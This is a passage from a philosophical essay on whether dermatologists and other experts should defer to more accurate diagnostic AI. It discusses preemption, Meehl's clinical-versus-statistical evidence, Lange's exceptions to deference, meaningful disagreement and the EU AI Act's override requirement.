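If she had always adopted the classifier's answer, she would have been right 900 times. Suppose she had instead kept her own answer for the 40 disputed moles where her reading seemed most compelling. If she was right about a quarter of those, as she was about the disputed moles in general, she would have corrected 10 of the classifier's mistakes and introduced 30 of her own, leaving her with 880 correct answers. Overriding the classifier improves her accuracy only if she is right more than half the time when she overrides it, and her overall record gives no reason to expect that.

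According to the track-record argument, as Lange (2025) puts it in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, if a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach the truth by replacing your own reasons with its answer. Any "half-measure", such as balancing your evidence against the source's, risks making you less accurate.

It is only a risk, because the dermatologist's one in four is an average over all the disputes. There may be a kind of mole on which she does better than the classifier, and if she could recognise it, overriding on those moles alone would take her above 900. Some half-measures are also harmless, since averaging two probabilities is sometimes more accurate than using either one. The burden is still on her to show that an exception will help. It isn't enough that her own reading seems right to her, because it also seemed right in the 150 disputes she lost.

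### From political authority to software

The idea behind the argument comes from the political philosophy of Joseph Raz, who asked when one person has the authority to tell another what to do. Raz held that an authority's directive is a preemptive reason, which means that it replaces at least some of your other reasons instead of being added to them. Someone has this authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by following your own judgement. For example, a mountain guide who tells a group to turn back has already considered the clouds, the hour and the slowest walker. A walker who weighs her order against his own view of the clouds is counting the clouds twice, and he may well get caught in a storm as a result.

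Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. As Jäger (2015) summarises her thesis in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, when you realise that an authority believes something, the rational response is to adopt the belief and replace all your previous reasons on the matter with the fact that the authority believes it. This view is known as preemption. Pozzi and colleagues quote another philosopher, Arnon Keren, who describes an authority's word as a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". An ordinary witness's word, by contrast, is one more piece of evidence to consider.

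Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees that authorities give preemptive reasons but thinks Zagzebski was wrong to justify this in Raz's way, because she overlooked important differences between authority over action and authority over belief. The examples illustrate one difference. The walker can turn back while still thinking the guide is mistaken, and the dermatologist can remove a mole on the software's recommendation while still thinking it is benign. Someone who defers in belief has to change her mind, so she needs a reason to think the authority's answer is true.

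Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann offer such a reason, and Hexsel defends their argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. It relies on defeaters, pieces of information that remove or weaken the support for a belief. Lange describes the defeaters in their argument as concerning the credibility of the source of your evidence. In the mole case, the source is the dermatologist's own method of diagnosing from what she sees. The mole's border is as smooth as before, but she has learned that the classifier diagnoses from photographs more reliably than she does, so she should no longer rely on her own method.

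Lange uses the name "AI Preemptionism" for preemption applied to software, a view he later rejects. A user who accepts it replaces her own reasons for or against a claim with the output of an artificial epistemic authority. Lange takes such an authority to be a system that is substantially better placed than the user to answer questions of a certain kind, and that the user correctly recognises as such. Some philosophers think that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons, which would exclude classifiers. Lange finds it very plausible that some systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject the belief-based accounts. His opponents could equally reply that people are mistaking these systems for authorities. The track-record argument doesn't depend on whether the systems count as authorities, since it requires only the two accuracy figures.

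Lange thinks preemption is in one respect more attractive for software than for people. Software doesn't get tired, gives more reproducible answers, and can improve faster than a person who needs decades to build expertise. He adds that it works without social or economic pressure. That is true of the program, but the company that sells it has a commercial interest in how often it raises the alarm.

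### A duty to follow the better system

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, claim that physicians will have an epistemic and professional obligation to align their verdicts with those of a superior system. They argue that a general practitioner who isn't sure how to interpret an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading scans, because the expert knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. If a system outperforms the expert in all these respects, the expert should defer to it for the same reasons. An expert who expects general practitioners to defer to her but refuses to defer to the system would have to explain what makes her case different.

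The dermatologist has little more reason than the general practitioner to rely on her own judgement, even though she has a firm opinion and he is unsure. A general practitioner who felt certain about a scan he had never learned to read should still defer to the expert. If the classifier really is that much better than the dermatologist, she should defer to it too, however certain she feels.

The argument's weak point is its conditional premise, which concerns future systems. Bjerring and Busch assume that these systems will be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any practitioner, and will have access to most of the relevant medical evidence. They set aside present shortcomings, such as results that other researchers can't reproduce, as "childhood diseases". They also allow that other considerations could outweigh the obligation. Medical judgement may contain practical know-how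 that nobody can encode in software, or patients may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis.

Pozzi and colleagues object that this makes the physician's know-how a subordinate resource, since she must justify relying on it whenever she disagrees with the system. It is fair to ask her for a justification, but only if Bjerring and Busch's assumptions are true of the particular system she is using. A physician doesn't have to defer to the mole classifier her clinic has just bought, even if a hypothetical successor might deserve deference.

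Bjerring and Busch mainly conclude that a physician who honours the obligation to defer to an opaque system will be unable to share information and deliberate with her patient as patient-centred medicine requires. They leave the conflict between this obligation and patient-centred medicine unresolved, and they do not recommend that medicine let machines make its decisions.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

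The track-record argument depends on evidence of past accuracy, which psychologists were collecting long before anyone built an image classifier. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of using data to make a prediction about a person. He and William Grove defined them more fully in a later article, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method relies on informal human judgement, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. For example, to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, a parole board could read his file and form an opinion, or a clerk could enter his age and number of convictions into a formula.

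Grove and Meehl report that across 136 comparisons the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one. The full meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies), *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered predictions about human health and behaviour. It found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians were more accurate in only a small minority of studies, no more than 5 per cent by one count in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) examined 67 studies of mental health practitioners from a 56-year period and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

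These results support the track-record argument well. They come from many fields and decades, and a clinician who expects to beat a formula by using her judgement would have to belong to a small minority. They support always deferring less well, because in more than half of the studies the formula had no substantial advantage. Where the two are equally accurate, the clinician has no reason based on accuracy to prefer the formula's answer to her own.

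The older comparisons were also about how to combine information, which people had often supplied. An interviewer's ratings could go into the equation along with test scores. The closest parallel for moles would be a dermatologist who grades the border, colour and diameter herself and lets a formula turn her grades into a probability. An image classifier both examines the image and combines the information, so researchers have to compare it with dermatologists directly.

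### Recent comparisons with experts

Researchers have made many such comparisons. Bjerring and Busch cite one from 2016 in which a program and two neuroradiologists had to distinguish a returning brain tumour from tissue that radiotherapy had killed. They also cite one from 2018 on referring patients with eye disease. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, discuss Microsoft's claims for its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which diagnosed written case descriptions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 2026 study of nail disorders tested four freely available language models, programs that work mainly with text but can also process pictures. The results differ widely:

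| Task | Software | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 brain scans | 12 correct | 7 and 8 correct (two neuroradiologists) |
| Referrals from retinal scans | 5.5% errors | 6.7% and 6.8% errors (the two best specialists) |
| 304 written cases | 85.5% correct | 20% correct (21 physicians) |
| 20 nail disorders in photographs | 25.0% correct | 70.6% correct (17 dermatologists) |

When both worked from the scans alone, the retinal system made about one fewer error per hundred patients than the best specialists. Bjerring and Busch note that the gap shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would. The system's record on scans alone is therefore the wrong basis for deciding whether a specialist with the full file should defer to it.

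Microsoft's comparison has the largest gap, but it is hard to apply to a clinic. Experienced physicians don't misdiagnose four out of five of their ordinary patients, so the cases or the working conditions must have been far from ordinary. The research had not been peer reviewed, and Carvalho and colleagues criticise the bold claims others have based on it. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* describes peer-reviewed research in *Nature* on two other systems, the German Mira and Google's Amie. They matched physicians on clinical reasoning and beat them on parts of diagnosis and treatment. All the patients were simulated and communicated only in text, and the experts behind the systems say the systems aren't ready for real medicine.

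In the nail study, the dermatologists did far better than the four language models, whose accuracy ranged from 15 to 35 per cent. Even when an answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the alternatives offered, the models identified only 13.9 per cent of the tumours, against 74.5 per cent for the dermatologists. Several models suggested antifungal treatment for a melanoma or another tumour under the nail. But the study had only 20 cases, the models had no specific training on nails, and the researchers' changes to the photographs may have hindered the models more than the dermatologists. The companies had also released newer models before the study appeared. Results from chatbots like these are poor evidence about purpose-built classifiers, and vice versa.

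*Human expertise or artificial intelligence?* also shows that diagnostic accuracy varies with expertise, so it means little to say that software outperforms "doctors" without specifying which ones. Residents, who are still in training, gave the right diagnosis as their first choice in 58.3 per cent of cases, board-certified dermatologists in 70.8 per cent and nail experts in 85.0 per cent. A system that is right 75 per cent of the time would be clearly better than the residents, about level with the board-certified dermatologists and worse than the nail experts. On Lange's definition, it could be an authority for the residents but not for the experts. Bjerring and Busch consider the similar idea that a junior clinician with less information may have a stronger obligation to accept a system's output than a senior one.

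In 2020 *The BMJ* published a review of studies that compared image-reading software with clinicians. According to Healthcare in Europe's *AI outperforming doctors*, the reviewers found that many of the studies were poor in quality and made arguably exaggerated claims, which could put millions of patients at risk. They called for high-quality evidence and transparent reporting (Medical Xpress, *Concerns over 'exaggerated' study claims of AI outperforming doctors*, 2020). Pozzi and colleagues cite Drogt and colleagues (2024) for the warning that claims that AI outperforms clinicians are often inflated and don't reflect what the systems can do in medical practice. Pozzi and colleagues add that such claims may lead people to doubt clinicians' authority without good reason.

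For the dermatologist, a useful comparison would test the classifier against people with her training, on moles like the ones she sees, with the information she normally has. It would also need an independent source for the right answers. If a panel of dermatologists decides the answers and misses a melanoma, the comparison counts a classifier that also misses it as correct and anyone who recognised it as wrong. Biopsies avoid most of this problem for moles that are removed, but moles left in place need follow-up over time.

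### Objections to preemption

If such a comparison has shown that the classifier is better than the dermatologist, preemption would require her to replace her reasons with its output. Philosophers had raised several objections to this when the authorities were people, and Lange argues that opacity makes each objection more serious.

An authority can be right more often than you and still lack information you have. If the patient mentions that another doctor shaved the mole last year, which could explain an irregular border, it would be absurd for the dermatologist to ignore this because the classifier is more accurate on average. She could ask a human consultant whether he had known about the shaving, but she can't ask the classifier. Lange fears that the classifier's success will lead users to assume that it already accounts for their reasons. He calls this an "AI infallibility bias" and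 thinks it could leave people worse off than if they had deferred to a human expert, whose mistakes are easier to detect.

How serious this problem is depends on the system. The mole classifier receives only a photograph, so the dermatologist knows it can't have used what the patient told her, even if she doesn't know how it processes the picture. If the software instead received the whole medical record, she couldn't tell whether the note about the shaving had affected the output. A defender of preemption can also drop the requirement that an authority's answer replace every reason. Hexsel defends a narrower version that allows you to rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. A natural candidate is a case in which you know something important that the authority doesn't.

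Lange discusses another objection, from Jennifer Lackey, that preemption can trap people in irrational or corrupt communities. If a sect has taught its members to regard the leader as an authority, then under preemption they should set aside the evidence that could expose him. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, Lackey (2016) concludes that we should never believe anything preemptively, but she also denies that we should always add an authority's reasons to our own.

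With software, the entrenched error could be undramatic. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera whose pictures cause the classifier to miss more melanomas. The dermatologists defer to the classifier and send the patients home without a biopsy, so nothing contradicts it, and the notes say "benign". If the developers later use those notes as training labels, they will build the mistake into the next version. Lange points out that a human authority sometimes reveals a failure by hesitating or contradicting herself, whereas these systems lack such signs.

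He overstates the contrast a little. A score of 0.52 indicates uncertainty if the classifier is well calibrated. A clinic can also run the classifier overnight on thousands of stored photographs with known biopsy results, a test no human expert would agree to take. Opacity makes it hard to spot a mistake from a single case, but the clinic can still check the classifier's record. The danger is that a clinic that always defers will stop collecting the results it needs for this check.

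Critics also object that someone who replaces her reasons with an authority's belief loses her own grounds for what she believes. Jäger calls Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach", after Thomas Hobbes, who argued that subjects should submit to a sovereign's judgement. The loss is clearest when the expert and the algorithm agree. If the dermatologist and the classifier both classify a mole as benign, preemption requires her to believe it only because of the classifier's result. If the clinic later discovered that the software was faulty, she would have no grounds left for her belief, even though her own reading was sound.

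Lange says that when a human expert takes over, you can usually reconstruct some of her reasoning because she works within a framework you share. A physician who defers to an opaque system gives up her own reasons without getting new ones. A defender could reply that the old reasons aren't lost, since the dermatologist can write down her own reading before she sets it aside and return to it if the software is discredited. This protects her diagnosis of that mole, but it does less to protect her ability to read moles if she spends years writing down readings that never make a difference.

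Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* against giving too much weight to opacity. People leave their homes because meteorologists predict a hurricane, and live near power stations that engineers have declared safe, without being able to follow the experts' reasoning. Ross considers this reasonable and ethical. She argues that our relation to some opaque systems may be similar enough for this trust in experts to serve as a model for using them, and that people mostly want transparency as a sign that a system is trustworthy, which they might establish in other ways.

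The comparison with hurricane forecasts works better for the patient than for the dermatologist. The patient can't follow how either the dermatologist or the classifier reaches a conclusion, so deferring to one is much like deferring to the other. But other meteorologists can check a hurricane forecast, while nobody can follow how the classifier reaches its score. The dermatologist would also be giving up her own grounds for a judgement, whereas most people have none about hurricanes. Ross has shown that opacity doesn't rule out deference, but it is still a reason to want the classifier to have a very good record before an expert gives up her own grounds.

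### Deference by default, with exceptions

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view of deference, on which an authority's answer is a "contributory" reason and not a preemptive one. He then turns this idea into a rule. The user should defer to a recognised artificial authority unless one of four conditions holds, in which case she should withhold her deference or reconsider it:

| Condition | Example in the clinic |
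| --- | --- |
| Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the system's validated domain | The lesion is under a fingernail, and researchers have tested the software only on skin |
| Reliability undermining: evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | The software flagged the last twelve moles of this type, and all twelve were benign |
| Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A melanoma specialist with an equally good record judges the mole benign |
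| Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions that another doctor shaved the mole last year |

Lange counts these as defeaters of two familiar kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the answer is wrong, such as the specialist's contrary opinion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the source that doesn't show the answer is wrong. If nobody has tested the software on nails, its score for the fingernail is no longer much evidence of melanoma, but it isn't evidence that the lesion is harmless either.

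The rule handles several of the objections well. It lets the dermatologist use what the patient told her and requires her to look out for recurring errors. In the original mole case, however, nothing suggests a domain mismatch or a recurring error, and she has no information that the software lacks. If the classifier is an authority for her and no comparable expert disagrees, she should defer and believe that the mole is a melanoma.

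When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's rule is hard to distinguish from preemption. The dermatologist's own reading of the border and the colour was supposed to count as one reason among others, but in this case it has no effect on what she should believe. If the reasons were contributory, a dermatologist who was 99 per cent sure might outweigh a classifier that returned 0.55. Under the rule she can't, unless she can present her reading as novel evidence, but the classifier has processed the same photograph. The rule is closer to a preemption view with exceptions, such as Hexsel's, than its name suggests.

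Lange claims three advantages for his account. It slows the loss of expertise, because experts have to remain active enough to notice when a condition holds. It gives a reason for human oversight based on finding the truth, in addition to the usual moral reasons. And it explains why distrusting some systems is rational, since users are right not to defer to software with a poor record or with training data that nobody can inspect. The claim about expertise is the most doubtful. The dermatologist uses some of her knowledge when she checks whether a lesion falls within the validated domain, but she could do this conscientiously for years and still get worse at telling melanomas from harmless moles.

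Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. They would have to show sustained accuracy in their domain, provide a way to check their reliability over time, and let users find out when one of the conditions holds. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical validation. The mole classifier might therefore qualify in a clinic that keeps good records but not in one that uses the same software and keeps no records.

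### When the expert is nearly as good

The condition about conflicting authorities causes the most trouble, because the dermatologist may be a comparably reliable authority herself. If she is, every disagreement between her and the classifier is a reason to withhold deference, so the rule does not help with the disputes it was meant to settle. She still has to choose whether to suspend judgement, ask a colleague or keep her own view.

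Lange could answer that the condition concerns other people. On the definition he uses, a system is an authority for someone only if it is in a substantially better position than she is, so she can't be comparable to it. But then a classifier that is only slightly better than she is isn't an authority for her, so on this reading too the rule doesn't require her to defer to it. This is a real limitation, because many of the disputes that worry physicians are between good specialists and software with a similar record, as in the comparison on retinal scans.

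The rule gives an answer when the gap is wide. A resident who correctly diagnoses 58 per cent of nail disorders should defer to a validated system that correctly diagnoses 90 per cent, if the other conditions allow it. But a dissenting specialist or a second program could change that answer. If a clinic ran five programs, each of which classified 90 per cent of moles correctly and made errors unrelated to the others', all five would agree on only about 59 per cent of moles. For the other 41 per cent, at least one comparably reliable system would disagree with the rest, and the user would have to withhold or reconsider her deference, even if four of the five agreed. Adding good advisers would therefore make deference rarer.

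Much depends on what "comparably reliable" means. Suppose that over 1,000 moles the classifier is right about 900 and a specialist about 880. They look comparable, but these totals are consistent with very different records in the cases on which they disagree:

| | Few disputes | Many disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed moles | 40 | 200 |
| Classifier right | 30 | 110 |
| Specialist right | 10 | 90 |
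| Classifier's share | 75% | 55% |

The specialist is right almost half the time if they disagree about 200 moles, so it makes sense not to defer to the classifier when she objects. If they disagree about only 40, the classifier is right in three out of four disputes, and her objection is a much weaker reason to abandon its answer. A clinic applying Lange's condition would do better to compare the specialist's and the classifier's accuracy on disputed moles than their overall accuracy.

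Even with the right figures, the condition treats comparability, which is a matter of degree, as a yes-or-no question. A specialist who just qualifies as comparable can suspend deference to the classifier altogether, while a colleague who just falls short makes no difference. If an authority's answer is one weighty reason among others, as Lange defines it, then each colleague's opinion should count in proportion to how often she is right when she and the classifier disagree.

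## Keeping the expert's judgement

Comparing records on disputed moles treats the dermatologist as one more instrument with an error rate, but she has also met the patient and will have to answer for what happens next. She may have learned something from the patient that the classifier never received, which would make her diagnosis more likely to be right. Her responsibility for the decision also gives her a claim to make it, whether or not she is right. People who defend the expert's judgement often treat these two arguments as one, although you could accept either and reject the other.

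### The broken leg

The best-known example of when an expert should overrule a formula comes from Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book did much to recommend formulas. A formula gives a probability of 90 per cent that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. You then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to insist that he will go because the formula has an excellent record. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are so rare that the data behind it contained none.

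The example is convincing because a broken leg is hard to mistake for anything else and obviously keeps a man at home. What a dermatologist learns about a patient is usually less decisive. Suppose the classifier's score of 0.9 is well calibrated, so moles with this score include nine melanomas for every benign mole. The patient then mentions that another doctor shaved the mole last year. This news would lower the probability of melanoma to 50 per cent only if earlier shaving were nine times as common among the benign moles with this score as among the melanomas. It would lower the probability to the 20 per cent cut-off for removal only if shaving were 36 times as common.

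A broken leg would easily pass a test like that. An earlier shaving of the mole might not, since doctors sometimes shave off a mole that turns out to be a melanoma. The dermatologist can therefore know something true and relevant that the classifier never received, and still be wrong to override the classifier. Lange's rule would let her withhold deference because of the shaving, but she would still have to ask how much it changes the odds.

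### What the patient says and how the patient looks

Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, interviewed 14 physicians who treat kidney transplant patients. The physicians had just tried software that estimates the risk that a patient will reject the new kidney or lose it within 90 days. Most stressed how much they learn from meeting the patient, and they warned against forming an opinion from laboratory results alone. One mentioned that patients sometimes tell nurses things they haven't told the doctor.

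Suppose a patient tells a nurse that he has stopped taking his tablets because they make him feel sick. If nobody has entered this in his record, the software will still return a low risk, and a physician who has heard about it should ignore the score. This is close to a real broken-leg case, because the physician knows the fact, knows that the software lacks it, and understands how it endangers the kidney.

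In *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, Hirmiz (2024) compares such cases to a chess program that reviews a finished game. The program marks one player's queen exchange as a blunder. But her opponent is a friend she has played for years, and she knows that all his plans depend on his queen, while hers rarely do. The exchange soon wins her the game. The program's assessment might be right for an average opponent, but not for this friend.

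Hirmiz also imagines a trans woman whose oestrogen is high because she injects it. Software that classifies the high level as a sign of illness might recommend treatment to lower it. Another imaginary patient, Dan, has chronic pain, and the software recommends opioids. He has feared them since watching a close friend struggle with addiction.

The injections explain the high oestrogen, so the software was wrong to treat it as a sign of illness. Dan's fear is a reason to give him something other than opioids, but opioids might still relieve his pain as well as the software predicted. A physician is right to override the software for Dan's sake, but doing so doesn't show that she predicts the effects of drugs better than it does.

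The expert's advantage in information also depends on what data the developers give the algorithm. They could add a field for hormone treatment or include the nurses' notes. Hirmiz accepts that enough data might eventually cover cases like these, but expects problems in rare or new situations, where the software wouldn't detect that its recommendation made no sense. That seems right, and it means an expert's advantage is greatest with unusual patients. She may have no such advantage when an ordinary patient has an ordinary mole.

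### Tacit skill

The kidney physicians also valued gut instinct. One said that very experienced colleagues sometimes act on it, and that she had often seen that they were not wrong. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words. A dermatologist who has examined tens of thousands of moles may find one worrying before she can say what is wrong with it.

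An expert's skill shouldn't be dismissed just because she can't describe it. But her judgement is then opaque in much the same way as the classifier's output, and if she asks her colleagues to trust it, she can hardly reject the output merely because nobody can explain it. Both then have to be judged by their track records, and a few remembered successes are a poor record because people tend to forget the hunches that came to nothing.

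It also matters what the instinct is responding to. If the dermatologist has a bad feeling about the photograph, she is giving a second reading of the same information the classifier used, but if she is uneasy because the patient looks ill, she may be responding to something the classifier never received. In the kidney experiment, the software predicted rejection and transplant loss more accurately than the physicians did. Their trust in instinct could still be justified, because a prediction exercise may leave out exactly what they would notice at the bedside. But the interviews show only that physicians value instinct, not that it is accurate.

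Hirmiz concludes that software of this kind is neither superior nor inferior to a physician overall, because it has far more data but doesn't understand how the facts about a patient fit together. She calls it an "epistemic nudge" and compares it to a urine test for drugs, which a clinician takes seriously while remembering that it can be wrong. The comparison is apt, but clinicians know how often a drug test gives false positives and adjust their confidence accordingly. Unless physicians also know how often the software is wrong when they disagree with it, they can give its output as much or as little weight as they like.

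A single successful override proves very little, as one of the most famous cases shows. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) retells how Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet missile warning centre on the night of 26 September 1983 when the system reported five American missiles on their way and rated the warning as highly reliable. Protocol required Petrov to report an attack, which would probably have led to a retaliatory strike. He reported a malfunction instead. A satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as a missile launch.

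Petrov later admitted that his decision was a 50-50 guess. If so, he couldn't tell whether the missiles were real, but he could still defend what he did by pointing to the millions of people who might have died if he had reported an attack that wasn't happening. His override was a good decision, but it isn't evidence that officers are better than satellites at detecting missiles.

### Answering for the decision

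The other case for keeping the expert's judgement rests on her responsibility rather than her knowledge. If the dermatologist sends the patient home with a melanoma, the patient can ask her why, complain about her or sue her. The classifier loses nothing by being wrong and can't apologise or explain itself. Kempt and colleagues argue that the software should not have the last word because it can't be responsible. They say that a physician who decides against the software and is mistaken has exercised her "prerogative to be wrong".

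The physicians whom Samhammer and colleagues interviewed also placed responsibility with the attending physician. They thought they would still have a duty to explain the software's results to the patient. One, who described herself as a counsellor, thought the physician could overrule the software but said that the final decision belongs to the patient, because a treatment the patient hasn't chosen is unlikely to work.

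An opaque recommendation can be very hard to explain. Hirmiz takes up an example from Bjerring and Busch about Mary, who has breast cancer. The software strongly favours removing both of her breasts and gives a low probability of success to the treatment she would prefer. Mary wants to know why. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects of each treatment, but he doesn't know why her preferred treatment scored so badly, so she has to choose without knowing the reason.

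These are good reasons for a person to make the decision, but they don't make that person's diagnosis more accurate. Suppose the software company agreed to accept all liability for missed melanomas. The dermatologist would have less to answer for, so this argument for leaving the decision to her would lose its force, but she would read moles just as well as before.

An expert who has the authority to decide can also decide in favour of the algorithm. The dermatologist could tell the patient, "I think this is harmless, but the software classified it as a melanoma and it has a very good record, so I'd like to take it off." She would be making the decision, explaining it honestly and taking responsibility for it. But she couldn't explain why the software classified the mole that way, and a patient like Mary might reasonably want to know that too.

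Responsibility may indirectly improve accuracy. A doctor who expects to answer for a diagnosis may look twice at the mole and ask another question about its history. But she would then be more careful about the software's output as well as her own opinion, and we still wouldn't know which of the two a careful person would choose.

### When a disagreement is meaningful

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel bring both arguments together in an account of "meaningful disagreement" between a physician and diagnostic software. They call any mismatch between the two a conflict and first ask what caused it. In their example, a physician uses software to check her assessment of three patients for breast cancer. She has miscopied the first patient's earlier treatment from the file, and the software has the correct information. For the second patient, the software misreads the images and reports very advanced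 cancer in someone with no complaints. For the third, the physician finds no cancer and the software reports an early stage, but neither has made an obvious error, and the physician can see how the software might have reached its result.

The software's answer should prevail for the first patient, where the physician made a mistake, and the physician's for the second, where the software malfunctioned. Only the third conflict is a meaningful disagreement. For that, Kempt and colleagues require that both answers be reasonable and that the physician recognise the limits of her own knowledge. She must also understand how the software reached its diagnosis well enough to treat it as an assessment of the evidence. The disagreement is then open to debate, even if nobody can settle it. She must also be free to disagree without being blamed merely because she turns out to be wrong.

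The physician then makes the decision, but she needs reasons for rejecting the output, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion. Kempt and colleagues base her right to decide on her moral responsibility, not on superior knowledge. This is the correct basis, and it makes their account compatible with the track-record argument, since a physician could accept the account in full and still believe the software's diagnosis every time.

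Their demand for understanding is harder to apply to the mole on the shoulder if nobody knows why the classifier returned 0.9. Kempt and colleagues class merely perceived disagreements as mistakes or malfunctions, and they compare software that only matches patterns to a parrot, with which nobody can really disagree. But calling the classifier's score a malfunction before the biopsy assumes that the dermatologist is right, which is the question at issue. The classifier also differs from a parrot in having a validated record of detecting melanoma.

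They relax the requirement for techniques such as radiomics, in which software extracts patterns from medical images that physicians can't see. They argue that a physician who deliberately orders such an analysis should expect surprises, so even a surprising result can lead to a meaningful disagreement. This is more realistic, but a physician can order an analysis without understanding its result. The dermatologist also ran the classifier deliberately, so her disagreement with it is meaningful under the relaxed requirement, though not under the stricter one.

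### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, so that an expert can override them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the current wording. Under Article 14(4)(d), a company must supply such a system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The company must also enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

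This duty doesn't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. EDRi, a European digital rights network, gives the new dates in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). The duties start on 2 December 2027 for many of the systems in Annex III, which includes uses in policing and the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that the later date covers AI in medical devices. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the postponement.

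The duty could change again before it applies to dermatology clinics. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves don't count as high-risk, though software that diagnoses melanoma would normally need outside certification. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed making medical device rules the main framework for such software, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

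Article 14, whenever it takes effect, lets the overseer override the system but sets no test for when to do so. A dermatologist could override it because she has found a scar under the mole or simply because the software irritates her. Other articles offer some help by requiring the instructions to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. But she can't tell from an overall accuracy figure who is usually right when she and the system disagree.

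The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities where this requirement would be disproportionate. The requirement applies only to acting on a match, so one person can reject a match alone.

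### Overriding badly

The power to overrule an algorithm is easy to misuse without a test for when to use it. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Legislators hoped that more low-risk defendants would be released. According to Weggemans, Megan Stevenson found that 90 per cent of defendants would have been released without having to put up money if judges had always followed the tool, but judges released fewer than a third on those terms. Within a few years the overall release rate was lower than before the law.

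At least 57 of every 100 defendants therefore did not get the release that the tool recommended. A judge sees the defendant and hears from lawyers, so some of these overrides may have rested on facts that the tool lacked. But Meehl's broken-leg example depends on such facts being rare, so an expert who overrides the tool in more than half of her cases probably has other reasons. Some judges may have weighed the risks differently, which a score can't rule out. Stevenson suggests that some didn't think the tool gave them any new information, and a separate survey indicated that judges generally considered their own judgement more accurate.

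Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the tool's recommendation to impose harsher conditions when the defendant was black than when a similar defendant was white. This disparity is harder to excuse than the number of overrides, because judges who disagree with the tool about acceptable risk should still treat similar defendants alike. It also shows that experts with discretion can use facts that should not count, as well as facts that the algorithm missed. Experiments are needed to find out how often overrides improve decisions overall.

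### The answer that is easiest to defend

Having to answer for a decision can also distort it. Hirmiz quotes a clinician from another study who found the prospect of using AI "very scary", because she expected trouble if she followed bad advice or ignored good advice. If one kind of trouble is worse than the other, she has a reason unrelated to the patient to prefer one answer.

Suppose a physician thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the software is wrong about a patient, and that either error would do the patient the same harm. Her hospital will regard it as understandable if she follows the software when it is wrong, but will blame her three times as much if she overrides it when it is right. If the milder blame counts as 1 unit, she can expect 0.7 units for following the software (0.7 × 1) and 0.9 for overriding it (0.3 × 3), so she protects herself best by following advice that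 she believes is probably wrong.

Kempt and colleagues describe two ways this pressure could affect diagnosis. Physicians may hesitate to suggest a rare disease when the software suggests a common one, or they may do what Kempt and Nagel feared and let the software give its diagnosis first, leaving nothing to disagree about. In either case, the physician formally has the final say but has stopped using it. Kempt and colleagues respond by separating responsibility from blame, so that a physician can be responsible for a wrong diagnosis without deserving blame for it. But they also think a physician who was wrong in agreement with the software may deserve less blame than one who was wrong in disagreeing with it, which makes agreement the safer choice. The prerogative to be wrong will protect physicians only if hospitals, insurers and courts respect it.

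The pressure can also lead experts to override the algorithm. Weggemans points out that the Kentucky judges could have avoided some of the discomfort of responsibility by pointing to the tool whenever a released defendant reoffended. Most of the time they didn't take that option. One possible reason is that a crime committed on bail is visible, whereas nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. A judge who fears criticism may therefore find detention easier to defend, whatever the score.

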